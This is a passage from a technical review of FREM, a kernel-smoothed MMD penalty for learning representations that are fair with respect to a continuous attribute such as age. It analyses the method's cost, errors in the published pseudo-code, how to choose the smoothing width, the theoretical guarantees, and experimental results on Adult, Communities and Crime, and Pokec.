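The number of operations still grows as n³, because multiplying A by K_Z takes n³ multiplications. For a batch of 1,024, that is about a billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in roughly a millisecond. The ordinary two-group MMD needs only about n² operations.

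Kernel penalties take much more time and memory when n is much larger. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives measurements for HSIC, a related penalty, on a dataset of 10,000 images. Training took 8.3 minutes and 2.1 GB of GPU memory with no penalty, and 33.2 minutes and 11.8 GB with exact kernel matrices. With 1,000 random Fourier features instead, it took 10.9 minutes and 2.7 GB.

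Random features would help FREM less at its usual batch sizes. With D features per person, the main matrix product takes n²D multiplications instead of n³. For a batch of n = 1,024, using 500 features would only halve the work, and the method would still need the n × n matrix A.

### The missing square root

The formula and the main algorithm take the square root of each person's sum before averaging, but the published pseudo-code omits this step, so it computes the average squared MMD. It is unclear which version produced the published results. The pseudo-code also uses an undefined variable, B, in place of the batch size n, so it won't run as printed.

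The squared penalty and the penalty with roots train the model differently. If dᵢ is person i's distance, the gradient of dᵢ² is 2dᵢ times the gradient of dᵢ. If dᵢ is 0.4 around age 70 and 0.04 around age 45, the weight on the age-70 term relative to the age-45 term is therefore ten times as large under the squared penalty. The squared penalty also weakens as training shrinks the distances. At a distance of 0.04, its gradient is only 8% of the gradient with the root, so the same λ has much less effect.

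The version with roots estimates the EIPM as defined, and its gradient stays strong when the distances are small, although much of it may then come from noise. The gradient is also undefined when a distance is exactly zero, and rounding errors can make a sum slightly negative, so the code should add a tiny constant before taking the root.

The squared version avoids these numerical problems. Dropping its self-pairs would also remove the small-sample bias, which isn't possible with the root. The squared version also has the same form as HSIC, with AᵀA as the similarity between people's attribute values.

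A small squared penalty still implies a small EIPM, because an average of distances can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance. If the average of dᵢ² is 0.0025, the average of dᵢ is at most 0.05. Developers who reuse an implementation should check whether it squares the distances before copying λ from the paper.

### The equal-opportunity version

For a continuous attribute, Kong and colleagues measure violations of equal opportunity with

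GEO = E_S | E[Ŷ | S, Y = 1] − E[Ŷ | Y = 1] |,

which is the GDP gap among people whose true outcome is positive. They adapt the penalty in the same way. For each person with a positive label, the method weights the other people with positive labels by closeness in S, compares them with the unweighted group of people with positive labels, and averages the distances. If the batch contains n₁ people with positive labels, the entries of A become

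Aᵢⱼ = K(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) / (total of K(Sᵢ, Sₗ) over the other people l with Yₗ = 1) − 1/(n₁ − 1)

for people j with a positive label, and zero for everyone else. The prediction error still uses the whole batch.

About 24% of the people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000, so the penalty uses only about 245 people from a batch of 1,024. Few people in their early twenties earn that much, so the estimates at those ages are poor and count for little in the average.

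Kong and colleagues' printed algorithm for this version has an error in its denominator, which sums the weights of everyone in the batch instead of only those with positive labels. Their formula has the correct denominator. With the wrong one, the weights sum to the local share of positive labels instead of 1, and the rows of A no longer sum to zero.

The penalty then stays positive even for a perfectly fair encoder. Let μ be the mean embedding of people with positive labels, and let q be the share of people near person i who have positive labels. If the representation has the same distribution at every age, person i's distance is about (1 − q)‖μ‖ instead of zero. For q = 0.24 and a standard normal representation, this is about 0.58. An encoder can reduce this distance by spreading people's representations further apart, without making the representation fairer.

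Kong and colleagues tested the equal-opportunity version on Adult, where it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and GEO than the three other methods they tried. This version doesn't apply to Communities and Crime, because a crime rate has no positive label. A developer could extend it to equalised odds by adding a second penalty of the same form for people with Y = 0.

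## Choosing the smoothing width

The penalty is useless at both extremes of the smoothing width γ. When γ is much larger than the range of the attribute, everyone gets nearly the same weight, 1/(n − 1). The weighted sample is then almost identical to the whole sample, and the penalty is close to zero whether or not the representation is fair.

When γ is much smaller than the gaps between people's ages, nearly all the weight goes to each person's closest neighbour, so the penalty compares a single point with the whole sample. If Z is a standard normal variable and σ = 1, the typical distance between the two is about 0.65 even when Z is independent of age. The code can also divide by zero, because in 32-bit arithmetic a Gaussian weight rounds to zero beyond about 14 widths, and a person may have no neighbour within that distance.

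A developer can partly compensate for a large γ by raising λ, because the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/γ². But a very wide kernel also detects fewer patterns. For large γ, the weight of person j in person i's window is roughly proportional to 1 − (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)²/2γ². The difference between the two mean embeddings is then approximately

(1/2γ²) × [2Sᵢ Cov(S, k(Z, ·)) − Cov(S², k(Z, ·))].

This is zero for everyone whenever k(Z, ·) is uncorrelated with both S and S². The penalty therefore removes linear and quadratic trends with age, but not a pattern that rises, falls and rises again.

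### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how many people a window really draws on. For person i it is

n_eff = 1 / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ².

The effective number of neighbours equals n − 1 when all the weights are equal and 1 when one neighbour has all the weight. For the 34-year-old in the earlier example, whose sample contained four other people, it is 1.02 with γ = 5 years and 2.9 with γ = 15 years.

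If the representation is independent of the attribute, the expected squared distance in person i's window is

V × (1/n_eff − 1/(n − 1)),

where V is the kernel variance, as before. This is the noise formula for bins, with n_eff in place of the number of people in the bin.

If the attribute is evenly spread between 0 and 1, a Gaussian window away from the ends has n_eff ≈ 2√π γn, or about 3.5γn. The table applies this formula to the two batch sizes in the experiments of Kong and colleagues, with V = 0.423. The noise is the typical distance that would be measured even for a perfectly fair encoder.

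| γ | Width in years (ages 17–90) | Bins with the same noise | n_eff, batch of 1,024 | Noise, batch of 1,024 | n_eff, batch of 200 | Noise, batch of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 28 | 36 | 0.11 | 7 | 0.24 |
| 0.03 | 2.2 | 9 | 109 | 0.06 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 6 | 181 | 0.04 | 35 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 7.3 | 3 | 363 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.06 |

A width of 0.05 is therefore about as noisy as six bins. Real ages are unevenly spread, so the noise is lower than this in the crowded middle of the range and higher among the oldest people.

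### The convergence theorem

How wide should γ be for a given amount of data? Kong and colleagues prove that, for large enough n and with probability at least 1 − 4/n, the estimated EIPM differs from the true one by less than a constant c times

γ² + (log n / √(nγ)) × √(1 + log N).

N is a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every critic to within a small error. It measures the size of the critic class.

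The first term is the smoothing bias. A window centred on age 40 contains people on both sides, so if the mean embedding changes steadily with age, the errors from the 38-year-olds and the 42-year-olds cancel, leaving only effects of order γ². One effect comes from curvature in the relationship between age and the mean embedding. The other arises when the window holds more people on one side, which pulls its average towards the more common ages.

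The second term is noise, and the nγ in it is proportional to the effective sample size. Ignoring the logarithms and the covering number, the total is smallest when γ is proportional to n^(−1/5), and the error then shrinks as n^(−2/5). Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as much data and a γ that is 29% smaller.

The rate and the constant c don't depend on the dimension of Z, but the covering number can, and for a Gaussian kernel its logarithm grows quickly with dimension. For MMD, a direct calculation gives a bound that doesn't depend on dimension. Each person's embedding has length 1, so the expected squared noise in the weighted average is at most Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² = 1/n_eff. This calculation also gives much smaller numbers than the theorem. For a batch of 1,024 and γ = 0.05, the theorem's noise term is about 0.97 before multiplying by c, even if the critic class is a single function,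 while the actual noise in the table is about 0.04.

This theorem applies to an encoder chosen in advance, while a second theorem covers every encoder in a class at once. If an encoder's estimated EIPM is at most δ, its true EIPM is at most δ plus a margin. The margin shrinks as in the first theorem, but it is larger for larger encoder classes. The critics have to be Lipschitz, meaning their scores change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. Critics in the Gaussian unit ball satisfy this with a constant of 1/σ.

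The margin is very large for a neural network. The encoder for Adult has at least 5,100 weights, and its log covering number is usually bounded by the number of weights times a logarithm. Even without that logarithm, and with c = 1, the margin for all 32,561 training records is about 18 when γ = 0.05, while MMD with a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 1.41. The theorem therefore shows that the constraint becomes accurate with enough data, but not that it is accurate for a dataset of this size.

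### The youngest and the oldest

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The smoothing kernel K is symmetric, non-negative and bounded, with a finite variance.
- The density of the attribute lies between two positive limits throughout its range.
- The joint density of inputs and attribute is twice differentiable in the attribute, with a bounded second derivative.
- As n grows, γ goes to zero but nγ goes to infinity.

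The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The normally distributed attribute in Kong and colleagues' own simulations violates it, because a normal density has no positive lower bound, although they call the assumption very mild. Where the density is low but positive, the constants become large, and one constant in the proof is 6 divided by the lowest density. About 0.1% of the people in the Adult test set are over 85, which is a density of about 0.015 when age is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so this constant would be about 400.

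A density with a positive lower limit also has to stop abruptly at the ends of the range, but the proof expands the density around each age as if there were people on both sides. A 17-year-old in Adult has no younger neighbours, so nothing cancels the error from the older ones. With evenly spread ages and γ = 5 years, the average age in a 17-year-old's window is 21. The bias at that age is of order γ rather than γ², and the effective sample size is half that of a window in the middle of the range.

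If the mean embedding changes linearly over the range, the estimated gap at either end is about 8% too small with γ = 0.05 and 16% too small with γ = 0.1. This matters for age discrimination, which may well be worst at the ends. The overall rate is probably unaffected, because the share of people near an end is proportional to γ, and an error of order γ for each of them adds only about γ² to the average.

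Local linear regression, a standard remedy in statistics, adjusts the weights so that the average age in each window equals the target age. Some weights then become negative, but the closed form for MMD still works.

### Are bins slower?

Jiang and colleagues analysed the same trade-off for estimates of GDP and concluded that smoothing provably converges faster than binning. With N people, the best bin width is proportional to N^(−1/3), and the mean squared error then shrinks as N^(−2/3). With a smoothing kernel, the best width is proportional to N^(−1/5), and the mean squared error shrinks as N^(−4/5). The typical errors are the square roots of these, N^(−1/3) and N^(−2/5). For a million people, ignoring constants, they are about 0.01 with bins and 0.004 with smoothing.

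Their proof gives only upper bounds, though, derived from the errors at individual values of the attribute. For someone near the edge of a bin of width h, the bin's average can be off by order h. But GDP is an average over everyone, and many of these errors cancel.

Let g(s) = m(s) − m̄ be the gap at attribute value s. If the gap has the same sign throughout a bin, the absolute value of the average of g equals the average of |g|, so binning causes no error. Error comes only from bins where the gap changes sign. In those bins, the gap and the share of people are both at most of order h, so the error is of order h².

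In one of Jiang and colleagues' simulated distributions, the attribute runs from 0 to 1, the true GDP is 1/48, and the gap changes sign once, at 0.5. With unlimited data, any even number of equal bins gives exactly 1/48, because a cut falls at 0.5. An odd number J underestimates it by a fraction 1/J², which is 11% with three bins and 0.8% with eleven.

Something similar holds for MMD. Let g(s) now be μ_s − μ, the difference between the mean embeddings. In a narrow bin where g isn't zero, a Taylor expansion puts the loss at about

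h² ‖g′⊥‖² / (24 ‖g‖),

where g′⊥ is the part of the rate of change of g that is perpendicular to g. So the bias of an averaged penalty is second order with bins as well as with smoothing, and the published rates don't establish that bins are slower. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations smoothing did give smaller errors, but that is evidence about particular distributions and sample sizes.

The rate for bins requires only a limit on how fast the mean prediction changes with the attribute, while the rate for smoothing requires second derivatives. Without second derivatives, the smoothing bias can be of order γ too.

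An exponent of 1/3 also appears in work on a different kind of fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained model's predictions so that people with the same underlying ability get the same distribution of predictions in every group. The method divides ability, which is continuous, into intervals. The paper proves that with about (n/log n)^(1/3) intervals, the remaining unfairness is at most of order (log n/n)^(1/3). For two groups, 10,000 people and a Lipschitz constant of 1, its formula gives 15 intervals.

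They also prove that, assuming only that the distributions change at a limited rate with ability, no method can estimate the best fair predictor with a mean squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The slow rate therefore isn't caused by using intervals. This doesn't settle the question for MMD penalties, because the intervals divide ability instead of the protected attribute. Unfairness is also measured as a squared Wasserstein distance, so its exponent isn't comparable with the exponent for an unsquared distance.

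### Smoothing in the simulations

Kong and colleagues also tried smoothing in the simulation with 100 people and a normally distributed attribute, where binning overestimated the EIPM. The attribute has a standard deviation of 1, so γ is in units of standard deviations. The table shows the bias.

| Correlation of Z with S | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.0542 | 0.0202 | −0.0002 |
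| 0.28 | 0.0359 | 0.0018 | −0.0207 |
| 0.36 | 0.0286 | −0.0043 | −0.0298 |

The near-zero bias in the first row is a coincidence. In this simulation, the people in a window centred on s have an average attribute value of s/(1 + γ²), because more people are near the middle. Smoothing alone therefore shrinks the measured differences by about 8%, 20% and 33% for the three widths. Noise pushes the estimate up, and with γ = 0.7 the two effects cancel when the correlation is 0.18. At the higher correlations the true EIPM is larger, about 0.10 and 0.13, so shrinking it by a third outweighs the effect of the noise.

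The effective sample size accounts for most of the upward bias. With γ = 0.3, it is about 40 in the centre of the distribution but 7 two standard deviations away. Adding the expected noise to the shrunken distances gives predicted biases of roughly 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 for the first row. Each prediction is about 0.01 too high, partly because the average of a square root is less than the square root of the average.

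The next table gives the root mean squared error, which also includes random variation.

| Correlation of Z with S | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | 2 bins | 4 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.062 |
| 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 0.36 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

Smoothing with the best γ clearly beats two bins, the best of the binned estimates, but with γ = 0.3 it is worse than two bins in every row and nearly as bad as four. Kong and colleagues' main comparison uses the best γ and the best number of bins, both chosen on the test data, so it doesn't show how much worse the results get when either is chosen badly.

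### One, three and ten dimensions

The next table gives root mean squared errors from the second set of simulations, for the smallest and largest samples.

| Dimensions | People | 2 bins | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
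| 10 | 100 | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

In one dimension, smoothing has only a small advantage. With 300 people, its best error is 0.020, compared with 0.026 for two bins and 0.022 for three. In ten dimensions, its best error is less than a third of the error with two bins, but only with γ = 0.7. With γ = 0.5, smoothing does slightly worse than two bins, and with γ = 0.3 it does as badly as four bins.

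The larger advantage may come from weaker dependence rather than from dimension itself. In this design, the correlation between the attribute and each coordinate of Z falls from 0.33 to 0.11 as dimensions are added, and the true EIPM falls from about 0.12 in one dimension to 0.08 in three and 0.05 in ten. A wide window blurs the dependence, but that matters little when there is little dependence to measure, and the lower noise still helps a lot.

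The results for γ = 0.7 also show why the width has to shrink as data accumulate. Even with unlimited data, estimates at this width would underestimate the EIPM by about a third, leaving errors of roughly 0.041, 0.027 and 0.016 in one, three and ten dimensions. In one dimension, the error is already close to this limit and hardly improves between 100 and 300 people. In three dimensions, it rises from 0.017 to 0.023 because the additional people remove noise that had been offsetting the smoothing bias. In ten dimensions, the error is only 0.006, probably because noise and bias nearly cancel there too, and it should increase with enough data.

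### Selecting γ on validation data

In a real application nobody knows the true EIPM, so the developer needs another way to choose γ. Kong and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data for validation, used it to select γ, then returned it to the training set and trained the final model. They don't specify which widths they tried or how they scored them.

A good way to choose γ is to train models with several values of both γ and λ and compare their trade-off curves on the validation data, using the same GDP estimator for all of them. The penalty itself can't be the score, because it generally shrinks as the window widens, and choosing the γ with the lowest penalty would favour the widest window.

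Another option is to choose the γ that best predicts each person's embedding from the embeddings of everyone else. The leave-one-out error is

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖k(Zᵢ, ·) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ k(Zⱼ, ·)‖².

A developer can compute this from the same matrices as the penalty, without training a model for each width. On average it equals the error in the estimated mean embeddings plus a term that does not depend on γ. However, the best γ changes with the encoder. For a perfectly fair encoder, the widest window gives the lowest error, but a penalty with that width would do almost nothing to keep the encoder fair. Choosing γ on an unpenalised model and keeping it fixed is therefore safer.

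Kong and colleagues didn't publish results for a range of γ on real data, but their comparison of smoothing kernels provides some indirect evidence about the effect of width. They tested triangular and Epanechnikov kernels with a width of 1.0, on attributes that run from 0 to 1, and found about the same trade-offs as with the Gaussian kernel. At that width, the Epanechnikov kernel is proportional to 1 − (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)² over the whole range, so the penalty detects only linear and quadratic trends. If the published width is the one they used, removing those trends worked about as well as using the Gaussian kernel on Adult and on Communities and Crime, and a developer may not need a narrow window on such data.

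The batch size matters too, because each training step estimates the penalty from one batch. By the n^(−1/5) rule, the best γ for a batch of 1,024 is twice the best γ for all 32,561 records in Adult, so a γ tuned for accuracy on the full dataset will be too narrow for training. More training steps don't solve this, because the upward bias from noise remains.

Larger batches allow a smaller γ. With all 1,794 communities in a batch instead of 200, γ could be about 36% smaller at the same balance of bias and noise. For Adult, γ also has a practical lower limit because the dataset records age in whole years. One year is about 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1, so when γ is below about 0.005, each window contains almost only people of exactly the same age, if the batch has any.

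## What the smoothed penalty guarantees and what trained models show

A head added to the encoder later receives only the representation Z, so its predictions can depend on age only if the distribution of Z does. If the EIPM is zero and the kernel is characteristic, Z has the same distribution at almost every age, and every head has a GDP gap of zero. Training never brings the EIPM to zero, so Kong and colleagues also prove a bound for encoders with a small positive EIPM.

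### A bound on every later head

Let f be a head, let v be one of the critic's functions, and let e be the largest difference between f(z) and v(z) at any representation z. At attribute value s, the head's gap is |E[f(Z) | S = s] − E f(Z)|. The proof takes three steps:

1. Replacing f with v changes each of the two averages by at most e, so the gap for f is at most the gap for v plus 2e.
2. Because v is one of the critic's functions, its gap is at most the IPM between the distribution of Z at s and the overall distribution.
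3. Averaging over the attribute turns the gap for f into its GDP and the IPM into the EIPM.

Therefore

GDP of f ≤ EIPM + 2e.

With MMD, the critic's functions have a norm of at most 1. A head f in the RKHS is ‖f‖ times a function in the unit ball, so its GDP is at most ‖f‖ × EIPM. For any other head, one can pick a function v in the RKHS that approximates it, which gives

GDP of f ≤ ‖v‖ × EIPM + 2e.

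If the EIPM is 0.05, a head with norm 2 has a GDP of at most 0.10. GDP can't exceed 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1, so at this EIPM the bound adds no information for heads with norms of 10 or more.

Functions in the unit ball of the Gaussian RKHS change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so a head whose slope reaches w has a norm of at least wσ. Linear heads, which Kong and colleagues use in their experiments, are not in this space, because every function in it is bounded. The bound covers a linear head only through a function in the space that approximates it over the range where the representations lie.

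A Wasserstein penalty would give a broader guarantee. Kong and colleagues show that if the critic can use every function with a slope of at most 1, any head with a slope of at most L has a GDP of at most L × EIPM. The guarantee covers linear heads, but computing this EIPM requires a separate search for each person.

All these bounds use the true EIPM, so a developer who wants to apply them should estimate it on people outside the training data.

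### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions use a threshold, such as interviewing everyone who scores above 0.6. Every function in the Gaussian RKHS is continuous, so any approximation of the threshold's jump from 0 to 1 must be wrong by at least 0.5 near the jump. This makes 2e at least 1, and the bound is then useless. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for smooth heads.

For example, suppose the representation is a single number, 0.05 for the older half of the population and −0.05 for the younger half. With σ = 1, the MMD between the halves is 0.10, so the EIPM is 0.05. A logistic head with a slope parameter of 1 gives the older half a score of 0.512 and the younger half 0.488, so its GDP is about 0.012. But a head that predicts "yes" whenever the number is positive accepts all the older people and none of the younger ones, which gives it a GDP of 0.5, the highest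 possible value.

A small change to the proof gives a bound that can cover thresholds. The proof uses only averages of the error from replacing f with v, so e can be the average of |f(Z) − v(Z)| over the population instead of its maximum. A smooth approximation to a threshold is poor only near the jump, so its average error is small if few people are there. In the example, everyone is within 0.05 of the jump, but if people's representations were spread around 0.05 and −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1, the same threshold would accept 52% of the older half and 48% of the younger half, a GDP of 0.02.

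The EIPM compares whole distributions, whereas GDP compares only mean predictions, so the same argument applies to the square of a head's output or to any other smooth function of it. A small EIPM therefore limits differences in the spread of scores as well as in their means, while a small GDP for the head alone limits only differences in means.

### Averages can hide a badly treated group

Suppose the oldest 2% of applicants score 0.5 below the overall mean and everyone else scores about 0.01 above it. Each group adds 0.01 to GDP, for a total of 0.02. A developer who sees only GDP can't tell this model from one in which every age is 0.02 away from the mean.

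The EIPM has the same weakness. If it is 0.05, up to 10% of people could be at ages where the distance is 0.5 or more. The squared penalty in the published pseudo-code sets a tighter limit. If the average squared distance is 0.0025, at most 1% of people can be at such ages.

Some definitions use the worst case instead. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures unfairness for an attribute with several values as the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two values. With a continuous attribute such as age, the largest estimated gap would often come from the ages with the fewest people, where estimates are noisiest.

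The smoothed penalty computes a distance for every person before averaging, so a developer can plot these distances against age to see whether they are much larger for the oldest applicants than for everyone else. The plot should also show the distance expected from noise alone at each age, which depends on the effective sample size there.

### Does a small MMD certify anything?

Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, object that penalties such as MMD "can misalign with true fairness goals". Their own standard is the total variation distance, which equals the largest difference in acceptance rates that any yes-or-no head can produce. For two groups of equal size, the best possible classifier identifies a person's group with probability

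½ × (1 + total variation distance).

In the example with representations at ±0.05, the MMD is only 0.10, but the total variation distance is 1 and a classifier can identify everyone's group. So we can infer little from a small MMD about what an arbitrary classifier could recover, although it still limits the gap between groups for any smooth head.

The objection also applies to Sinigaglia and colleagues' main method, which compares the Fourier transforms of two distributions at random frequencies and averages the squared differences. This average is a squared MMD, and if the frequencies follow a normal distribution, the kernel is Gaussian. But their method matches each group to a standard normal distribution instead of matching the groups to each other. This fixes the scale of the representation, so the encoder can't lower the penalty just by shrinking it.

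Their experiments also provide some evidence on MMD. On German credit data, a classifier trained on representations from the Variational Fair Autoencoder identified people's gender 71.7% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing the more common gender. The dataset has only 1,000 people, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the representations leak much information about gender.

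Their results on Adult show why the choice of test classifier matters. Logistic regression correctly identified gender 67% to 72% of the time from three of the representations they compared, while deeper networks did so 75% to 85% of the time. With the two best representations, the deeper networks were correct only about 57% of the time.

Sinigaglia and colleagues also propose a simpler penalty that matches only the mean and variance of each coordinate. They prove that when the groups have equal means, the best logistic regression for predicting the group gives the representation no weight. This guarantee protects only against logistic heads. The MMD bound is also limited to a class of heads, but a much larger one.

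### Testing heads on new people

Instead of bounding the gap for every head, a developer could train several heads and measure the gap of each. But Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that however many criteria of this kind a pair of groups satisfies, their distributions may still differ, and some other criterion then detects the difference. The MMD between the groups is the largest violation among all criteria with a norm of at most 1.

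Luo and colleagues therefore search for the worst head. They point out that bounds estimated on training data can be too low for new data, and they find that theoretical upper bounds are typically too loose to be practical. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the data in two and train an encoder on the first part.
2. Train an adversary on the first part to predict the protected attribute from the representation.
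3. Run the adversary on the second part and calculate a confidence interval for the difference in its "yes" rate between the groups.
4. Release the encoder only if the whole interval is within a limit that the user has set.

For two groups, the head that best predicts the attribute, as measured by covariance, also has the largest demographic parity gap. The adversary in step 2 is therefore an attempt to find the head with the largest gap.

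Suppose the second part contains 5,000 people from each group, and the adversary outputs "yes" for about half of each. The standard error of the difference is about 0.01. If the measured difference is 0.05, the developer can be 95% confident that the true value for this adversary is below about 0.07. This test has no smoothness condition, whereas a limit of 0.07 from MMD with a norm-based bound would cover only smooth heads.

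Its weakness is that it assumes the best possible adversary, and a stronger classifier could later find a larger gap. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, each of six earlier methods either exceeded the fairness limit in at least 10% of trials or predicted less accurately than Luo and colleagues' method. The six did not include FREM, and the new method handles discrete attributes, not continuous ones. A developer could adapt the idea by training strong networks to predict age from a fixed FREM representation, then measuring the GDP of the networks' outputs on new people.

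### What parity costs when outcomes differ

In the earlier lending example, 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones would repay, so a model that satisfies demographic parity must make mistakes. If the lender approves a share r of each group, the two groups' error rates are at least |0.8 − r| and |0.6 − r|, which add up to at least 0.2 for any r. Zhao and Gordon published a similar result for fair representations in 2022.

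The same argument works for a continuous attribute. Let p(s) be the share of people at attribute value s with a positive outcome. A yes-or-no model with the same approval rate r at every age has an error rate of at least

E_S |p(S) − r|.

Suppose that at four equally common ages, 10%, 50%, 50% and 10% of people have high incomes. Any model that satisfies parity misclassifies at least 20% of people. A model that answers "no" for everyone misclassifies 30%, so parity leaves little room for useful predictions.

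Requiring equal error rates as well makes the problem much worse. Matsui Smola and Smola measure predictive signal as the MMD between the representations of people with positive and negative outcomes in the same group. Let ε be the MMD between the two groups, and let ρ be the larger of the two MMDs between groups among people with the same outcome. If the groups' positive rates are p_a and p_b, then

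signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_a − p_b|.

If both kinds of unfairness are zero, the signal must also be zero. For a yes-or-no decision, the signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With positive rates of 80% and 60% in the two groups, and with ε and ρ both 0.02, the signal can be at most 0.2 in either group.

A penalty on parity alone doesn't constrain ρ, so it doesn't have to remove the predictive signal. Suppose the lender could predict repayment perfectly and approved 70% of each group. The decisions would satisfy parity and still be informative, but the error rates would differ between groups. The lender would reject one in eight of the older applicants who would repay but none of the younger ones, and would approve a quarter of the younger applicants who would default but none of the older ones.

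Matsui Smola and Smola consider only two groups, but their algebra carries over to age. Let μ_{y,s} be the mean embedding of people with outcome y and attribute value s, and let μ_y be that of everyone with outcome y. Splitting each average by outcome gives

μ_s − μ = p(s)(μ_{1,s} − μ₁) + (1 − p(s))(μ_{0,s} − μ₀) + (p(s) − p̄)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where p̄ is the overall share of positive outcomes. Rearranging this, taking norms and averaging over S gives

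E_S |p(S) − p̄| × ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ ≤ EIPM + R,

where R is the average distance between people of the same outcome at one age and at all ages. The first factor on the left is the GDP of the true outcomes. The more outcomes vary with age, the less signal remains for given values of the EIPM and R. FREM penalises only the EIPM. Adding its equal-opportunity penalty and the matching one for people with negative outcomes would also push R towards zero, and with it the signal.

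Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair encoder, including a variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty, on Adult, COMPAS and newer census data from California. Most of the resulting models retained much less signal than the theoretical limit allows. A rule with a separate, partly random threshold for each group came much closer to the limit, but using it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

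### How Kong and colleagues tested FREM

The bound limits how unfair a later head can be, but it doesn't show how much accuracy FREM loses in practice. Kong and colleagues measured that loss on Adult and on Communities and Crime, using an encoder with one hidden layer of 50 units, and averaged the results over five random splits. They describe the splits as 80/20, but the sample sizes they list for Communities and Crime (1,794 and 200) amount to 90/10.

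The experiments compare FREM with six other methods. Reg-GDP and Reg-HGR penalise the predictions directly, using estimates of GDP and the HGR coefficient (maximal correlation) respectively. Another method trains an adversary to predict the attribute from the representation. The other three, LAFTR, sIPM and ordinary MMD, are two-group methods, so the attribute is split at its median or mean.

On plots of accuracy against GDP, FREM had the best trade-off on both datasets.

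The next table uses two other measures of dependence between a model's predictions and the attribute, the HGR coefficient and mutual information. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent. Accuracy on Communities and Crime is 1 minus the mean absolute error, and the two-group methods split the attribute at its mean.

| Method | Accuracy, Crime | HGR, Crime | Mutual information, Crime | Mutual information, Adult |
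|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.904 | 0.569 | 0.346 | 0.396 |
| FREM | 0.851 | 0.104 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Reg-HGR | 0.847 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.192 |
| Reg-GDP | 0.836 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
| MMD, two groups | 0.851 | 0.128 | 0.053 | 0.230 |
| sIPM, two groups | 0.832 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.268 |
| LAFTR, two groups | 0.846 | 0.375 | 0.169 | 0.281 |
| Adversary | 0.851 | 0.384 | 0.226 | 0.388 |

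On Adult, FREM reduced the HGR coefficient from 0.474 to 0.172, while accuracy fell from 0.847 to 0.827. The unpenalised model was about nine percentage points more accurate than always answering "no", and FREM lost two of those points. Its predictions still depended on age, with about 44% of the original mutual information remaining.

Predictions on Communities and Crime worsened more than one would expect from the accuracy column. Their mean absolute error rose 55%, from 0.096 to 0.149. Kong and colleagues don't give the error of a model that predicts the same crime rate everywhere, so it's hard to judge how much useful information the predictions still contain.

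FREM's lead over ordinary MMD is also modest on this dataset. At the same accuracy, ordinary MMD with two groups split at the mean gave an HGR coefficient of 0.128, compared with 0.104 for FREM. The test set has only 200 communities, and in a sample that size even an ordinary correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Averaging over five splits reduces this noise, but the comparison has no standard errors. The gap between FREM and the adversary or LAFTR is much too large for noise to explain.

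### Overfitting and the direct penalties

FREM did better than Reg-GDP on GDP itself, which is surprising because Reg-GDP penalizes only the predictions and so should lose less accuracy. Reg-GDP had the better trade-off on the training data but lost that advantage on the test data, and Kong and colleagues conclude that it overfitted.

This is plausible for Communities and Crime, where the network's first layer alone has 6,100 weights, more than three for every training community. FREM constrains the representation more than parity in one set of predictions would, which may have limited what the network could memorise. Overfitting is a less obvious explanation for Adult, which has 32,561 training records for a network of similar size.

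Differences in tuning could also have contributed. Kong and colleagues say they used validation data to choose FREM's smoothing width, but they don't describe a similar search for the other methods' settings. Stronger regularisation or earlier stopping might have helped Reg-GDP, and trying either would be a simple way to check the overfitting explanation.

### Results on social networks

Kong and colleagues repeated the comparison on two samples from the social network Pokec, each with about 33,000 users for training and 17,000 for testing. The task was to predict a user's field of work, reduced to two categories, and the protected attribute was age. They used two kinds of graph neural network, which combine information from connected users.

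Here FREM did only about as well as Reg-GDP and Reg-HGR. The methods also had similar trade-offs on the training data, so there was no sign of overfitting for FREM to prevent. FREM still did better than the adversarial method and than MMD with two age groups.

The Pokec test sets are much larger than the 200 communities, so their results deserve more weight in the comparison with direct penalties. They suggest that a developer who has plenty of data and needs only one fair model gains little accuracy from penalising the representation. The reason to penalise it would be to protect heads trained on it later.

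### Changing the kernels

Kong and colleagues tried the triangular and Epanechnikov kernels both for smoothing and as the representation kernel. As the representation kernel, the triangular kernel did about as well as the Gaussian, and so did the Epanechnikov kernel on Communities and Crime. On Adult, the Epanechnikov kernel was numerically unstable, and they left it out.

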